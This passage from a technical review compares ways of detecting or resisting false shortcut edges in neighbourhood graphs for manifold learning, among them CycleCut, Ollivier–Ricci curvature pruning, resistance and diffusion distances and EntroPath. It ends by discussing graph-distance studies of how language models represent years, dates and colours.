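A false edge shortens many routes, so many shortest paths should use it. Cukierski and Foran proposed finding false edges by their betweenness centrality, which is the number of pairs of points whose shortest path runs along the edge. In 2012 Gashler and Martinez thought this was perhaps the most effective method in use, but noted that it sometimes removes correct edges and does not indicate when to stop removing edges.

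Betweenness works best on surfaces, where the shortest paths are spread over many parallel edges and a false edge stands out. On a curve, the correct edges also carry many shortest paths. If each point on the line of length 1 from the earlier example is linked only to the next, a false edge between positions 0.4 and 0.6 carries the shortest paths of 49% of all pairs, but the correct edge just before position 0.4 carries 48%. If the false edge joins the two ends instead, it carries 25%, and so does every correct edge.

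A narrow neck between two broad regions of a surface causes the same problem. In Brevdo's example of a dumbbell, the correct edges in the middle have high betweenness. The doorway in TwoRoom is another such neck.

A false edge can also have low betweenness because it lies beside a shorter false edge, which nearly all the shortest paths use until it is removed. Brevdo therefore recalculates betweenness in rounds and flags a few edges each time.

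### Random walks

Brevdo's own method asks how easily a random walk gets from one end of an edge to the other. The walk starts at one point and, before each step, stops with probability p. Otherwise it moves on at random, with nearer neighbours more likely. The neighbour probability of two points is the probability that a walk from the first stops at the second. If P is the table of probabilities for a single step, the table of neighbour probabilities is

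N = p·(I − (1 − p)·P)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. This formula adds up walks of every length, so the result depends on all the routes between two points and not only on the shortest.

For example, take two groups of ten points, with every pair inside a group linked and a single edge joining the groups. Let the walk choose among neighbours with equal probability and stop with p = 0.1. A walk that starts at one end of the joining edge has a 2.6% chance of stopping at the other end and a 7.7% chance of stopping at any given neighbour in its own group, because many more routes lead to that neighbour.

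Brevdo flagged the edges with the lowest neighbour probabilities and found that this improved distance estimates more than earlier rules did. The method keeps the flagged edges so that the graph stays connected, but gives them a large penalty during the search for shortest paths, so a path uses one only if there is no other way. It then measures the chosen path with the original edge lengths.

The researcher has to decide in advance what share of edges to flag. In the damaged TwoRoom graph, flagging 1% would mark about 375 edges, although only two of them went through the wall.

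### Cutting large cycles

An edge that jumps between distant parts of a manifold closes a large cycle, made of that edge and the long path along the manifold between its endpoints. Gashler and Martinez's CycleCut algorithm searches for such cycles and breaks them. It ignores a cycle if the rest of the graph contains a shorter path between two of its points than the cycle does, because the cycle then doesn't surround a real hole. The remaining cycles count as large if they have at least 12 edges.

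When CycleCut finds a large cycle, it reduces the capacity of every edge in the cycle and removes those whose capacity reaches zero. By default each edge starts with a capacity of 1, so all the cycle's edges are removed at once. After breaking all the large cycles, it tries to put the removed edges back one at a time and leaves out only those that would complete a large cycle again, and it never splits a connected graph.

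On a surface, this usually removes false edges rather than correct ones because a bundle of false edges is thinner than the surface. In the folded sheet described earlier, CycleCut removed all 63 false edges and no others. The threshold of 12 came from simulations with random points in two to four dimensions, where almost all ordinary cycles were shorter than this.

On a thin curve, the false edge may be indistinguishable from the other edges in the cycle. If 20 points form a chain and a false edge joins its ends, the cycle has 20 edges, and removing any one of them breaks it. CycleCut removes all 20 and restores 19. It leaves out the last one it tries to restore, which may well be a correct edge in the middle of the chain.

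CycleCut also removes correct edges around holes left by unsampled regions. On a Swiss roll with a star-shaped hole, it removed 28 such edges. Gashler and Martinez found that this hardly changed the layout, but they used an algorithm other than Isomap. Graph distances are more sensitive, because the shortest path between two neighbours on opposite sides of the cut then goes all the way around the hole.

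### Ollivier–Ricci curvature

When two points are truly adjacent, most of their neighbours are shared or close together. At a false edge, the neighbours of one endpoint are far from those of the other. Ollivier–Ricci curvature measures this difference, and Saidi and colleagues' ORC-ManL algorithm uses it to prune edges.

To calculate the curvature of an edge between x and y, spread one unit of mass evenly over the neighbours of x, leaving out y. Then move it so that it lies evenly over the neighbours of y, leaving out x. Moving an amount of mass costs that amount times the number of edges it crosses. The lowest possible total cost is the transport distance W, and the curvature is

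κ(x, y) = 1 − W.

The general definition divides W by the distance between x and y, but ORC-ManL counts every edge as one hop at this stage, so that distance is 1. If x and y have the same neighbours, no mass has to move and κ = 1, the highest possible value. If the only way from one set of neighbours to the other is through the edge itself, all the mass travels three hops (to x, to y, then to y's neighbours) and κ = −2, the lowest possible value.

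ORC-ManL has two stages:

1. It marks an edge as a candidate if κ ≤ −1 + 4(1 − δ).
2. It takes all the candidates out of the graph and measures the graph distance between the endpoints of each, now using real edge lengths. It deletes a candidate for good if this distance is more than π(π + 1)(1 − λ)/(2√(24λ)) times ε, the longest edge allowed. It puts the other candidates back.

Saidi et al. set δ = 0.8 and λ = 0.01 throughout. With these values, an edge is a candidate for deletion if its curvature is −0.2 or lower, and the algorithm deletes it if the detour is longer than about 13.1·ε.

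The second stage needs its check because correct edges can also have negative curvature, especially long ones, whose endpoints share fewer neighbours. The limit of 13.1·ε comes from the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues. Saidi and colleagues define a short-circuit edge as one whose endpoints are more than (π + 1)·r0 apart along the manifold, where r0 is the radius of the tightest bend. The theorem's curvature condition converts this threshold into a multiple of ε, which, unlike r0, is known to the researcher.

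When λ = 0.01, that condition requires ε to be below about 0.31·r0. If it isn't, the default limit can be too high. On the flat spiral from the first section, an edge of 1 unit between neighbouring turns replaces a path of 9.5 units. The graph contains this edge only if ε is at least 1, so the limit is at least 13.1. This is more than 9.5, so ORC-ManL puts the false edge back. With λ = 0.1, the limit would be about 3.8·ε, and ORC-ManL would delete the edge if ε were 1.

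### What the theorems cover

Saidi and colleagues prove that as noise shrinks to zero, the probability that every short-circuit edge has a curvature of −1 or lower approaches 1. They also prove that as the number of points grows, every point is very likely to have many correct edges with a curvature of +1. A third theorem supports the limit on the detour. They add that in practice the data may have too much noise or too few points for curvature alone to be reliable.

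The theorems apply to smooth manifolds without a boundary, such as a circle. They do not cover a timeline or the Swiss roll, because both have boundaries. They also require that noise move each point by less than a third of the smaller of r0 and the branch separation s0.

The theorems also require ε to be below s0 − τ, where τ is the largest distance by which noise can move a point. Noise can bring the endpoints of a short-circuit edge no closer than s0 − 2τ. The theorems therefore cover only false edges with lengths between s0 − 2τ and s0 − τ, which exist because of noise. They don't cover a graph whose k or ε is simply too large.

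### Tests on simulated shapes

The experiments go beyond these conditions. ORC-ManL removed every false edge from eight of the ten simulated shapes, and it removed 0.0% of the correct edges on all ten. The table shows five of the shapes. Each cell gives the share of false edges removed, followed by the share of correct edges removed.

| Shape | Length rule | Curvature alone | ORC-ManL |
|---|---|---|---|
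| Two crescents | 98.6% / 0.1% | 100% / 12.3% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Cassini oval | 0.0% / 1.3% | 100% / 10.9% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Swiss roll | 40.0% / 2.3% | 100% / 14.8% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Two paraboloids | 26.5% / 34.7% | 100% / 18.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Hyperboloid and paraboloid | 73.8% / 18.9% | 98.9% / 18.1% | 89.4% / 0.0% |

Curvature alone removes nearly all the false edges, but also more than a tenth of the correct ones. The detour check restores the correct edges. ORC-ManL used the same settings for every shape, whereas the length rule had a cut-off chosen for each shape.

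In the last row, curvature alone removed 98.9% of the false edges, but adding the detour check lowered this to 89.4%. The two surfaces are separate, so any other path between the endpoints of a false edge must use another false edge that is still in the graph. Curvature probably missed a few false edges, and these provided short detours that made neighbouring false edges look correct.

At least seven of the ten shapes consist of separate pieces, such as two concentric circles. These are easy cases for the detour check, because removing all the false edges leaves no path between their endpoints. The Swiss roll is closer to the problem that most studies face. Isomap unrolled the noisy Swiss roll only after ORC-ManL had pruned the graph.

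Results on real data are harder to judge. On images of handwritten digits, ORC-ManL removed 14.9% of the edges between images of different digits and 7.9% of those between images of the same digit. Saidi and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these percentages, since an edge between a 4 and a 9 may be correct and an edge between two 4s may be false.

### A faster curvature

Computing W means solving an optimisation problem for every edge. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) replaces W with a distance that has a simple formula. The method picks a tree from the edges of the graph, in which only one path connects any two points. Removing an edge from the tree splits the points into two sides. The formula multiplies the edge's length by the difference between the two neighbourhoods' masses on one side. In the simplest version, the distance is the sum of these products over all edges of the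 tree. If the graph is itself a tree, this gives the same curvature as Ollivier's definition.

In tests on finding communities in networks, the original curvature took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as the new one. For pruning, the paper substituted the new curvature for the original in ORC-ManL and used ten simulated data sets of 4,000 points each. Both versions pruned accurately. Without the detour check, the new curvature removed fewer correct edges than the original.

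The paper uses δ = 0.75 and λ = 0.01 because they gave the best scores for both versions. These scores could be calculated because the false edges were known, which they are not in a language model. The new curvature also depends on the choice of tree, as the paper acknowledges. One option is the tree of shortest paths from a chosen point, but this tree is likely to include false edges because they shorten paths.

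### December to January, and 1999 to 1900

The graph alone is not always enough to identify a false edge. An edge from 1999 to 1900 wrongly closes a timeline into a loop, but the resulting graph can have the same structure as one for a yearly cycle, where the edge from December to January is correct.

Suppose 100 points represent the years from 1900 to 1999, evenly spaced along a curve, and the graph links each to the five on either side. A single short edge also joins 1999 to 1900. The other neighbours of 1900 are three hops from those of 1999, so this edge has a curvature of −2. Without it, the endpoints are 99 steps apart, which exceeds the limit of about 66 steps (13.1 times the longest edge, which spans five). ORC-ManL therefore deletes the edge. CycleCut also deletes it, because the way round the loop takes about 20 hops.

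The 100 points could instead be dates spread over a year, with a wider gap around New Year that only one edge crosses. The graph would have the same links, and both methods would again delete the closing edge, but here that edge is correct because the dates form a true cycle.

The two methods differ if the closing is as densely linked as the rest of the loop:

| How the loop closes | CycleCut | ORC-ManL |
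|---|---|---|
| Through a single edge | deletes that edge | deletes that edge |
| Through as many edges as elsewhere | cuts the loop at an arbitrary place | leaves the loop closed |

Each row holds for both the timeline and the yearly cycle. In the second row, every point's surroundings look the same, so no rule that uses only the links and their lengths can identify the edges around New Year or the turn of the century. CycleCut, for example, might cut the yearly cycle in June instead of at New Year.

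Gashler and Martinez also used CycleCut to deliberately cut loops that really exist in the data. They took small windows from a panoramic photograph, in which a full turn of the camera returns to the starting view. Cutting this loop let Isomap lay the views out flat with little distortion. They suggest showing the layout both with and without the cut. That is reasonable for visualization, but if the graph distances themselves are needed, the cut would make two almost identical views the farthest apart.

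More closely spaced data can sometimes show whether an edge is false. If the year is a cycle, using daily instead of monthly points should shorten the steps around New Year along with all the others. If the years 1900 to 1999 form a timeline whose ends happen to lie close together, adding points for each month shortens the steps along the timeline but hardly changes the gap between 1999 and 1900. This test requires concepts with intermediate values, and it fails if the ends of the timeline actually touch.

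### Small samples

Most of these signals compare an edge with many others around it, and a small data set may have too few edges for that. The six points on the letter C are an extreme case. At k = 3, the false edge A–F has a curvature of 0, which is the lowest in the graph but still above the threshold of −0.2, so ORC-ManL keeps it. A–F is on three of the 15 shortest paths, but so are the correct edges A–B and E–F, so this count does not distinguish it from them. The graph also has too few points for a cycle of 12 edges.

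The result can depend heavily on k, as a graph of the 12 months of the year shows. If each month is linked only to the one before and the one after, every edge has a curvature of −2, because no two adjacent months share a neighbour. ORC-ManL marks all 12 edges as candidates, finds no path between any endpoints without them, and deletes them all. If each month is linked to the nearest two on either side, ORC-ManL keeps every edge. CycleCut cuts open the ring of 12 edges but leaves the second graph unchanged, because six hops are enough to go round it. CycleCut never cuts a graph of the seven days of the week, because a loop through seven points cannot have 12 edges.

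A false edge can also make correct edges near it look false. In the timeline of 100 years, suppose the graph links each year to only two on either side. The false edge between 1900 and 1999 then lowers the curvature of the two correct edges at 1900 to −0.5 and −0.67. ORC-ManL first removes all three edges as candidates for deletion. This leaves 1900 with no path to any other year, so it deletes all three permanently. The same happens at 1999, so pruning removes the false edge but leaves both 1900 and 1999 infinitely far from every other year.

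The detour check stops working with larger neighbourhoods. If the longest edge in this graph spans eight years, the limit is 105 years, which is longer than the whole timeline, so ORC-ManL puts the edge from 1999 to 1900 back. A lower limit would remove that edge, but the researcher would have to choose the limit without knowing which edges are false.

### Pruning by eye

With a hundred points, a researcher can look at the graph and delete the edges that seem wrong, as researchers studying language models have done. This can work where the algorithms fail, because a person can use knowledge that the graph does not contain, such as the anatomy of the brain's folds in the flattening work described earlier.

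In a language model, the equivalent knowledge is usually the calendar or the colour wheel, which the study also compares the distances with. Deleting an edge from 1999 to 1900 because the years are far apart can raise the correlation with the calendar from 0.61 to 1, as in the earlier example of a line joined at its ends. The higher correlation is then partly a result of using the calendar to choose which edge to delete. It could also be misleading, because an edge is false only if it jumps across the manifold. If the model's activations ran continuously from 1999 back to 1900, the edge would be correct, and the disagreement with the calendar would be a finding about the model.

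An automatic rule avoids this problem only if the researcher sets δ and λ, like k, without looking at the reference structure. Researchers can also run a fixed rule on shuffled or simulated data to see how often it deletes correct edges. However the edges were removed, readers can judge the result more easily if the study lists the removed edges and reports the distances before and after pruning.

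## Are there distances that depend less on any single edge?

Some distances change much less than the shortest-path distance when a graph gains a false edge, but most of them do not measure length along the manifold. The shortest-path distance is sensitive to a false edge because it depends only on the shortest route. If a thousand routes between two points are each 10 units long and one false route is 1 unit long, the shortest-path distance is 1, while the average route length is 9.99.

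### Resistance distance

Resistance distance treats the graph as an electrical circuit in which each edge is a resistor, with a resistance equal to its length. The distance between two points is the voltage needed to push one unit of current from one to the other. If several routes join the points and share nothing but their ends, their reciprocals add up:

1/R = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + …

Two separate routes of length 10 therefore give a resistance of 5. For any connected graph,

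R(i, j) = M(i, i) + M(j, j) − 2M(i, j),

where M is the pseudoinverse of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian has −1/length in the cell for each edge, and diagonal entries that make every row sum to zero.

Adding an edge of length w between two points lowers their resistance from R to Rw/(R + w). If R is already small because many routes join the points, one more edge lowers it only slightly.

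One example is a graph of 11 groups in a row, with five points in each group. Each point has an edge of length 1 to every point in the neighbouring groups and none within its own group. A false edge of length 1 joins one point in the first group to one in the last. The table compares this graph with a chain of 11 points that also has a false edge of length 1 between its ends.

| Graph | Pair of points | Shortest path, before → after | Resistance, before → after |
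|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | ends of the false edge | 10 → 1 | 10 → 0.91 |
| Groups of five | ends of the false edge | 10 → 1 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Groups of five | two other points in the same end groups | 10 → 5 | 0.72 → 0.66 |

In the grouped graph, the false edge halves the length of the shortest path between the other two points but lowers the resistance between them by only 8%. On the chain, using resistance does not reduce the false edge's effect, because only one correct route connects the points.

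The drawback is that resistance does not grow in proportion to length. In the grouped graph without the false edge, the resistance is 0.24 between points in the second and fourth groups and 0.48 between points in the second and tenth, so four times the length gives only twice the resistance. With 50 points per group, the two values are 0.020 and 0.023. Most of the resistance then comes from the edges at the two points, so it depends little on the distance between them.

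*A circuit framework for robust manifold learning* (Nilsson and Andersson, 2007) uses the circuit view to estimate geodesic distances. Its estimates were more stable than Isomap's but less accurate locally.

### Diffusion distance

Diffusion distance compares random walks that start from the two points. At each step, a walk moves to a nearby point, with closer points more likely. If Pᵗ(i, z) is the probability that a walk from i is at z after t steps, then

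D(i, j)² = Σ (Pᵗ(i, z) − Pᵗ(j, z))² / π(z),

where the sum runs over all points z, and π(z) is the share of time that a very long walk spends at z. Two points are close if walks from them tend to end up in the same places. A single false edge has little effect if few of the walks cross it.

Diffusion distance levels off once the walks from two points no longer overlap. Suppose the walks on a long, evenly sampled line have spread out with standard deviation s. Points 2s apart have about 80% of the largest possible diffusion distance, and points 4s apart have 99%. Points 8s apart and points 80s apart have practically the same diffusion distance. Longer walks extend the range over which the distance keeps growing, but they make nearby points harder to tell apart.

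*EntroPath* (Rola, 2026) compared several distances with the true distances on an evenly sampled Swiss roll of 2,000 points with slight noise. The Spearman correlation was 0.50 for diffusion distance, 0.53 for straight-line distance and 0.83 for shortest paths.

### EntroPath

Rola's own method, EntroPath, also combines many routes but stays closer to length. It gives each edge of a k-NN graph the weight

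A(i, j) = exp(−length² / (σᵢσⱼ)),

where σᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The weight of a route is the product of its edge weights, so routes with long edges count for very little. EntroPath adds up the weights of all routes with exactly m steps and takes the logarithm:

D(i, j) = −log [(A/λ)ᵐ](i, j),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. EntroPath builds on the maximum-entropy random walk, which in a graph with equal edge weights makes all routes of m steps between two points equally likely. An ordinary random walk instead drifts towards densely sampled regions.

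D behaves like a squared distance. The squared edge lengths of a route of length L with m equal steps sum to L²/m, so the square root of D is comparable to a length. Rola proves that D, suitably scaled, approaches the squared geodesic distance as the sample grows and the walks become short relative to the manifold. The proof covers manifolds without a boundary, so it applies to a loop but not to a timeline. D is not a true metric, because its value between two points can exceed the sum of its values from each of them to a third point.

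The sum works as a soft minimum. If the squared edge lengths along a false route add up to 10 less than those along each correct route, the false route has the same weight as about 22,000 (e¹⁰) correct ones. In EntroPath, the correct routes can therefore outweigh a false edge only if there are very many of them, which is plausible with thousands of points and dozens of steps.

EntroPath sets m automatically from how quickly the walk spreads, but the researcher still has to choose k. On the evenly sampled roll, it typically set m to 57, close to the best value of 65. Rola varied k on two Swiss rolls, one evenly sampled and one much denser near the centre, and compared EntroPath with four other random-walk methods, including diffusion maps, which use diffusion distance. The scores are Spearman correlations between the true distances and those in a two-dimensional layout, averaged over 30 samples.

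| Sampling | k | EntroPath | Diffusion maps | DTNE | HeatGeo | PHATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 0.955 | 0.841 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.697 |
| Even | 10 | 0.963 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.865 |
| Even | 15 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| Even | 20 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.687 | 0.683 | 0.716 |
| Uneven | 5 | 0.774 | 0.720 | 0.764 | 0.657 | 0.589 |
| Uneven | 10 | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.683 |
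| Uneven | 15 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.741 |
| Uneven | 20 | 0.877 | 0.731 | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.768 |

EntroPath has the highest score in six of the eight settings. On the even roll, its score falls by 0.15 between k = 10 and k = 20, when false edges appear, while DTNE's falls by 0.27. Diffusion maps do better at k = 15 and 20, but only in the layout. Diffusion distances match the true distances poorly, so this advantage doesn't help a study that needs distances.

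EntroPath compares less favourably with shortest paths. At k = 15, its distances scored higher than shortest paths on the even roll (0.877 against 0.829). On the uneven roll they scored 0.882, below both shortest paths (0.934) and straight-line distance (0.899). Rola attributes the high straight-line score to the dense centre, where most of the points lie and the sheet has not yet wound far. Rola also writes that EntroPath leads all methods on the uneven roll once the distances are turned into a layout, but in the article's full results Isomap scores higher, at 0.918 against 0.875.

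EntroPath's win on the even roll may also depend on the choice of k. A correct graph with 2,000 points should give a correlation close to 1, so the shortest-path score of 0.83 suggests that k = 15 was already too large for shortest paths. They might have done much better at k = 5 or 10, but Rola reports no shortest-path scores for those values. In a further test at k = 15, increasing the noise lowered EntroPath's correlation from 0.878 to 0.774 and that of shortest paths from 0.834 to 0.650. EntroPath therefore tolerates an overly large k better, but these tests do not show that it beats shortest paths with a well-chosen k.

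### Raising edge lengths to a power

Another approach keeps the shortest path but makes long edges disproportionately expensive. *Power Weighted Shortest Paths for Clustering Euclidean Data* (2019) defines the distance as the smallest value, over all routes, of

(ℓ₁ᵖ + ℓ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the edge lengths and p is at least 1. With p = 2, five steps of length 1 cost 5 before taking the root, while a single jump of length 5 costs 25. For comparisons with a timeline it is better to leave out the root, because the costs of consecutive stretches then add up as lengths do.

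Since long jumps are penalised, one can link every pair of points and avoid choosing k. *Approximating Nearest Neighbor Distances* (Cohen, Fasy and colleagues, 2015) gives a geometric reason for squaring edge lengths (p = 2). Suppose a path can go anywhere in space, and the length of each small step is multiplied by the distance to the nearest data point. Crossing an empty gap of width ℓ in a straight line then adds ℓ²/4 to the path's total. Cohen, Fasy and colleagues prove that the smallest possible total between two data points is always between a twelfth and a quarter of the smallest sum of squared edge lengths.

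When every pair of the six points on the letter C is linked, the shortest path from A to F depends on the power p. With p = 1, it is the straight line of 4 units. With p = 2, the direct edge and the route through all six points both total exactly 16. With p = 3, the direct edge totals 64 and the route along the letter totals 32.4, so the shortest path follows the curve.

More data also helps. On the spiral described earlier, a jump of 1 unit connects points that are 9.5 units apart along the spiral. With p = 2, the jump has a squared length of 1. If the points are 0.2 apart, the squared edge lengths along the spiral sum to about 1.9, so the shortest path takes the jump. If they are 0.05 apart, the sum is only about 0.48, so the shortest path follows the spiral. Squaring also counteracts the bias toward long edges that noise creates. In the earlier example, where noise adds 3 to every squared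 distance, the squared lengths of five edges of true length 1 sum to 20, while a single edge of true length 5 has a squared length of 28.

However, squaring the edge lengths makes shortest paths even more likely to use a false edge that is shorter than the correct ones. If neighbouring points are 1 unit apart and the false edge is 0.5 long, squaring reduces the false edge's weight to 0.25 and leaves the correct edges' weights at 1.

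The distance also depends on how densely the data cover the manifold. *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean first-passage percolation and distance learning* (2018) proves that, with suitable scaling, the sum approaches a density-weighted length as the sample grows. On a d-dimensional manifold with density f, this is the smallest possible value of

∫ 1/f(x)^((p−1)/d) ds.

For p above 1, sparse stretches count for more. Suppose two stretches of a timeline are both 10 units long, but one has a point every unit and the other every 0.1 units. With p = 2, the first adds 10 to the distance and the second adds 1. Using cosine distance as the edge length has nearly the same effect. Setting p = 0 gives the earlier expression for hop counts, which have the opposite bias.

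This bias can help find clusters, which is the main purpose of these distances, but it is a problem for measuring how a model spaces the years. *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching* (2024) reports that the simple sum is too inaccurate in practice even as an estimate of the density-weighted length.

Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, penalise edges by their Ollivier–Ricci curvature κ instead of their length. Up to a constant, each edge's length is multiplied by

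1 + (1 − log((κ + 2)/2) / log(3/2))^q,

where the researcher chooses q. An edge with κ = 1 keeps its length, one with κ = 0 counts double, and with q = 3 an edge with κ = −1 counts about 21 times. This avoids the sharp cut-off of ORC-ManL, which can miss false edges just above its threshold. But in the earlier ring of 12 months, where every edge has a curvature of −2, the formula makes all the edges infinitely long.

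### Averaging over thinned graphs

Wanderlust, which Bendall and colleagues introduced in 2014, orders cells by developmental stage. To limit the effect of short circuits, it measures shortest paths in many randomly thinned copies of a neighbourhood graph and averages the results.

If each copy keeps 5 of every point's 15 neighbours, a false edge that comes from only one end point's neighbour list appears in a third of the copies. On the spiral, the average distance between its ends is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 9.5, or about 6.7 units, compared with 1 unit in the full graph. The median would be 9.5 units, the correct distance, because most copies do not contain the edge.

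Thinning works less well when several false edges cross the same gap. If ten points each chose one such edge, at least one survives in 98% of the copies, and even the median distance is wrong. Thinning also works poorly on a simple chain, because removing any edge breaks it. The method therefore suits large data sets with a few isolated false edges, such as the TwoRoom graph in which only two edges passed through the wall.

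Wanderlust assumes a single path without branches, as *Cytofkit* notes, so it could order points along a timeline but not around a colour wheel. The user also has to choose the starting cell. *Cell-specific network constructed by single-cell RNA sequencing data* compared Wanderlust's ordering with the cells' collection times. With 758 cells from six time points, the accuracy was 0.92 or 0.93, depending on the form of the input data. With 372 cells from four time points, it was 0.62 or 0.73. Neither test compared the average with a single graph, so they do not show how much the thinning helped.

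### Thresholded distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte transform distances before comparing brains with computer models. They choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replace each distance d by

- 0 if d is at most l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

The lower threshold suppresses small differences that may be noise, and the upper one suppresses differences between points that are already clearly distinct. If the table of transformed distances is used directly, short circuits do not spread, because each entry depends only on its own pair. But all pairs beyond u count as equally far apart, so the table cannot be used to measure the length of a timeline.

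To recover longer distances, Lin and Kriegeskorte link pairs closer than u and compute shortest paths, using the transformed distances as edge lengths. Each resulting distance is still the minimum over all paths, so one false edge can change many entries. Subtracting l from every edge offsets some of the noise. In the earlier example, noise lengthens a path of five unit edges from 5 to 10, but a single five-unit edge only to about 5.3. Subtracting 1.2 from each edge reduces these lengths to 4.0 and 4.1, so the two routes are almost equal again. But if l exceeds the spacing between neighbouring points, whole stretches of the curve shrink to zero length.

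Lin and Kriegeskorte saw this effect when they tried to identify the layers of image-recognition networks from their activations. They trained ten copies of one network from different random seeds and matched each layer of one copy to the layers of the others. With shortest-path distances, accuracy fell steeply as l increased. It hardly depended on u, because a path can cover the same distance in a few long steps or many short ones.

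The thresholded tables without shortest paths identified layers and brain regions about as well as ordinary distances, but not better. In the network tests with more noise, ordinary distances did better than heavily thresholded ones. In these analyses, Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced distances with their ranks before thresholding, so the path lengths are not lengths in the original space.

### Measuring along a fitted curve

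A researcher can also fit a smooth curve to the data and measure along it, as at least one study of language models does. If the curve is γ(t), and points i and j lie at the parameter values tᵢ and tⱼ, the distance between them is

∫ |γ′(t)| dt from tᵢ to tⱼ.

A fitted curve has no edges, so two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral can be close without creating a shortcut. The fit also averages out noise, whereas a path from point to point zigzags. The main setting is the smoothness of the curve. A curve that is too stiff cuts off bends, and one that is too flexible follows the noise and becomes too long.

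The method assumes that the data form a single curve, and the researcher has to decide whether it is open or closed, so they can't use the distances to test whether the hours of the day form a line or a loop. A surface requires a similar decision, for example between a flat sheet, a cylinder and a sphere.

Fitting a curve also requires an order for the points. If t is the calendar year, the distance along the curve from the first year always increases with the year, even if the activations are random, so Spearman's coefficient between the two is 1 by construction. A fit that ignores the calendar must infer the order from the positions, usually by alternately assigning each point to the nearest place on the curve and adjusting the curve. It can then assign a point to the wrong turn of the spiral, just as a graph can connect points on different turns.

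### Robustness and length

| Method | Effect of one false edge | Settings | Can it be read as a length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | can shorten up to half of all distances | k or ε | yes, if the graph is correct |
| Resistance | small if there are many parallel routes | k or ε | no, more routes make it smaller |
| Diffusion | small if few walks cross the edge | graph or kernel width, number of steps | no, it levels off |
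| EntroPath | smaller if correct routes are numerous | k | approximately, after taking the square root |
| Power-weighted path | small for long edges, large for short ones | power, and k if not all pairs are linked | only if density is even |
| Curvature-weighted path | small if the edge has very negative curvature | k or ε, strength of the penalty | only if correct edges have similar curvature |
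| Average over thinned graphs | smaller for an isolated edge, hardly smaller for a bundle | k, neighbours kept, number of graphs | roughly, but it mixes correct and false lengths |
| Thresholded shortest path | can still change many distances | two thresholds | no, if it uses ranks |
| Fitted curve | none, as there are no edges | shape, smoothness, sometimes the order | yes, if the curve is correct |

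Methods that combine many routes offer little protection against false edges when the graph contains only a few concepts, each represented by one averaged activation. If the concepts form a chain with edges of equal length, and a false edge of the same length joins its ends, the graph becomes a ring. Shortest paths, resistance, diffusion distance and EntroPath must then all give the two ends the same distance as any other pair of neighbours.

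Treating each prompt's activation as a separate point would create more parallel routes. But it would also bring back the noise and the need for a large k, both of which averaging avoids.

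## What have neighbourhood graphs shown about language models?

Researchers have used graph distances to show that a language model's activations for years lie in order along a curve, and that its embeddings of calendar dates form a loop. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, the most detailed of which is by Modell and colleagues. They warn that their method is fragile. Most related work from 2026 measures distances without a graph.

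### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues wanted to test the prediction of their theorem that distance along a manifold of activations is proportional to distance between concept values. They used three data sets:

- **Years.** These are activations for 1900 to 1999 from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. To isolate the part that concerns years, they followed earlier work by Engels and colleagues and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions.
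- **Dates.** These are text embeddings of "1st January" to "31st December". A text embedding is a vector that summarises a whole text, and the OpenAI model they used produces 3,072 numbers for each.
- **Colours.** These are embeddings from the same model of a short text that names a colour, with names from a survey by the web comic xkcd.

For each set, they built a k-NN graph with the smallest k that connected all the points, which was 10 for the years. If there were one evenly spaced point per year, k = 2 would usually be enough, so the activations are probably clustered or unevenly spaced.

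They then ranked the activations by graph distance from the average activation for 1900. The ranking matched chronological order almost perfectly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.97 and a Spearman coefficient above 0.99. The Kendall coefficient means that about 1.5% of pairs are in the wrong order.

These figures rule out a large short circuit but not a small one. Suppose the years are evenly spaced and a very short false edge near the middle of the century skips a fraction s of the line. Kendall's coefficient is then 1 − 2s² and Spearman's is 1 − 3s³. An edge that skips 12 years would give 0.97 and 0.995, which is consistent with both reported values. Small random errors in the order would also be consistent with them, so the coefficients can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

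### Reducing the number of dimensions

The distances in the text embeddings matched the calendar or the colour wheel only after Modell and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their first few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The representations of years did not need this step because the sparse autoencoder had already reduced them to a few dimensions.

The reduction can help a neighbourhood graph by removing any noise in the discarded directions, which would otherwise inflate short edges as described earlier. But it can also harm the graph by bringing separate branches together, because it can only shorten straight-line distances. For example, a helix projected along its axis becomes a circle, with all its turns on top of one another.

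The discarded components often show clear structure, so Modell and colleagues doubt that these are mostly noise. They think it more likely that the model represents similarity in a richer way than a simple calendar or colour wheel does. The match therefore holds for a selected part of each embedding, and the number of components kept is another setting that can affect the result.

The choice of colour names also matters. Modell and colleagues removed names for weakly saturated and very bright colours, and some other outliers. Greys lie in the middle of a colour wheel, so shortest paths between opposite hues could have cut across the wheel if greys had been left in. Even after removing these names, they considered the match with hue only weakly plausible.

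### A logarithmic scale for years

The years were in the right order but not evenly spaced. When Modell and colleagues plotted graph distance against the number of years between two dates, the points did not follow a line, and recent years were farther apart than early ones. They therefore replaced each year with

log(2019 − year),

where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the halfway point of the century is 1970. The Pearson correlation between graph distance and distance on the new scale was 0.99.

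Graph distances would have a correlation of about 0.93 with ordinary calendar distances even if the activations followed the logarithmic scale exactly. Without the scatter plot, someone who looked only at the correlation coefficient might have concluded that the model spaces the years evenly.

The fit is good evidence that recent years are more spread out, but not that 2019 has a special role. Distances on a scale of log(2030 − year) have a correlation above 0.99 with distances on the 2019 scale, so the two are hard to tell apart. Modell and colleagues also chose the new scale after seeing that calendar time did not fit, and tested it on the same activations. A test on another model with a different release date would give stronger evidence.

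### The loop of dates

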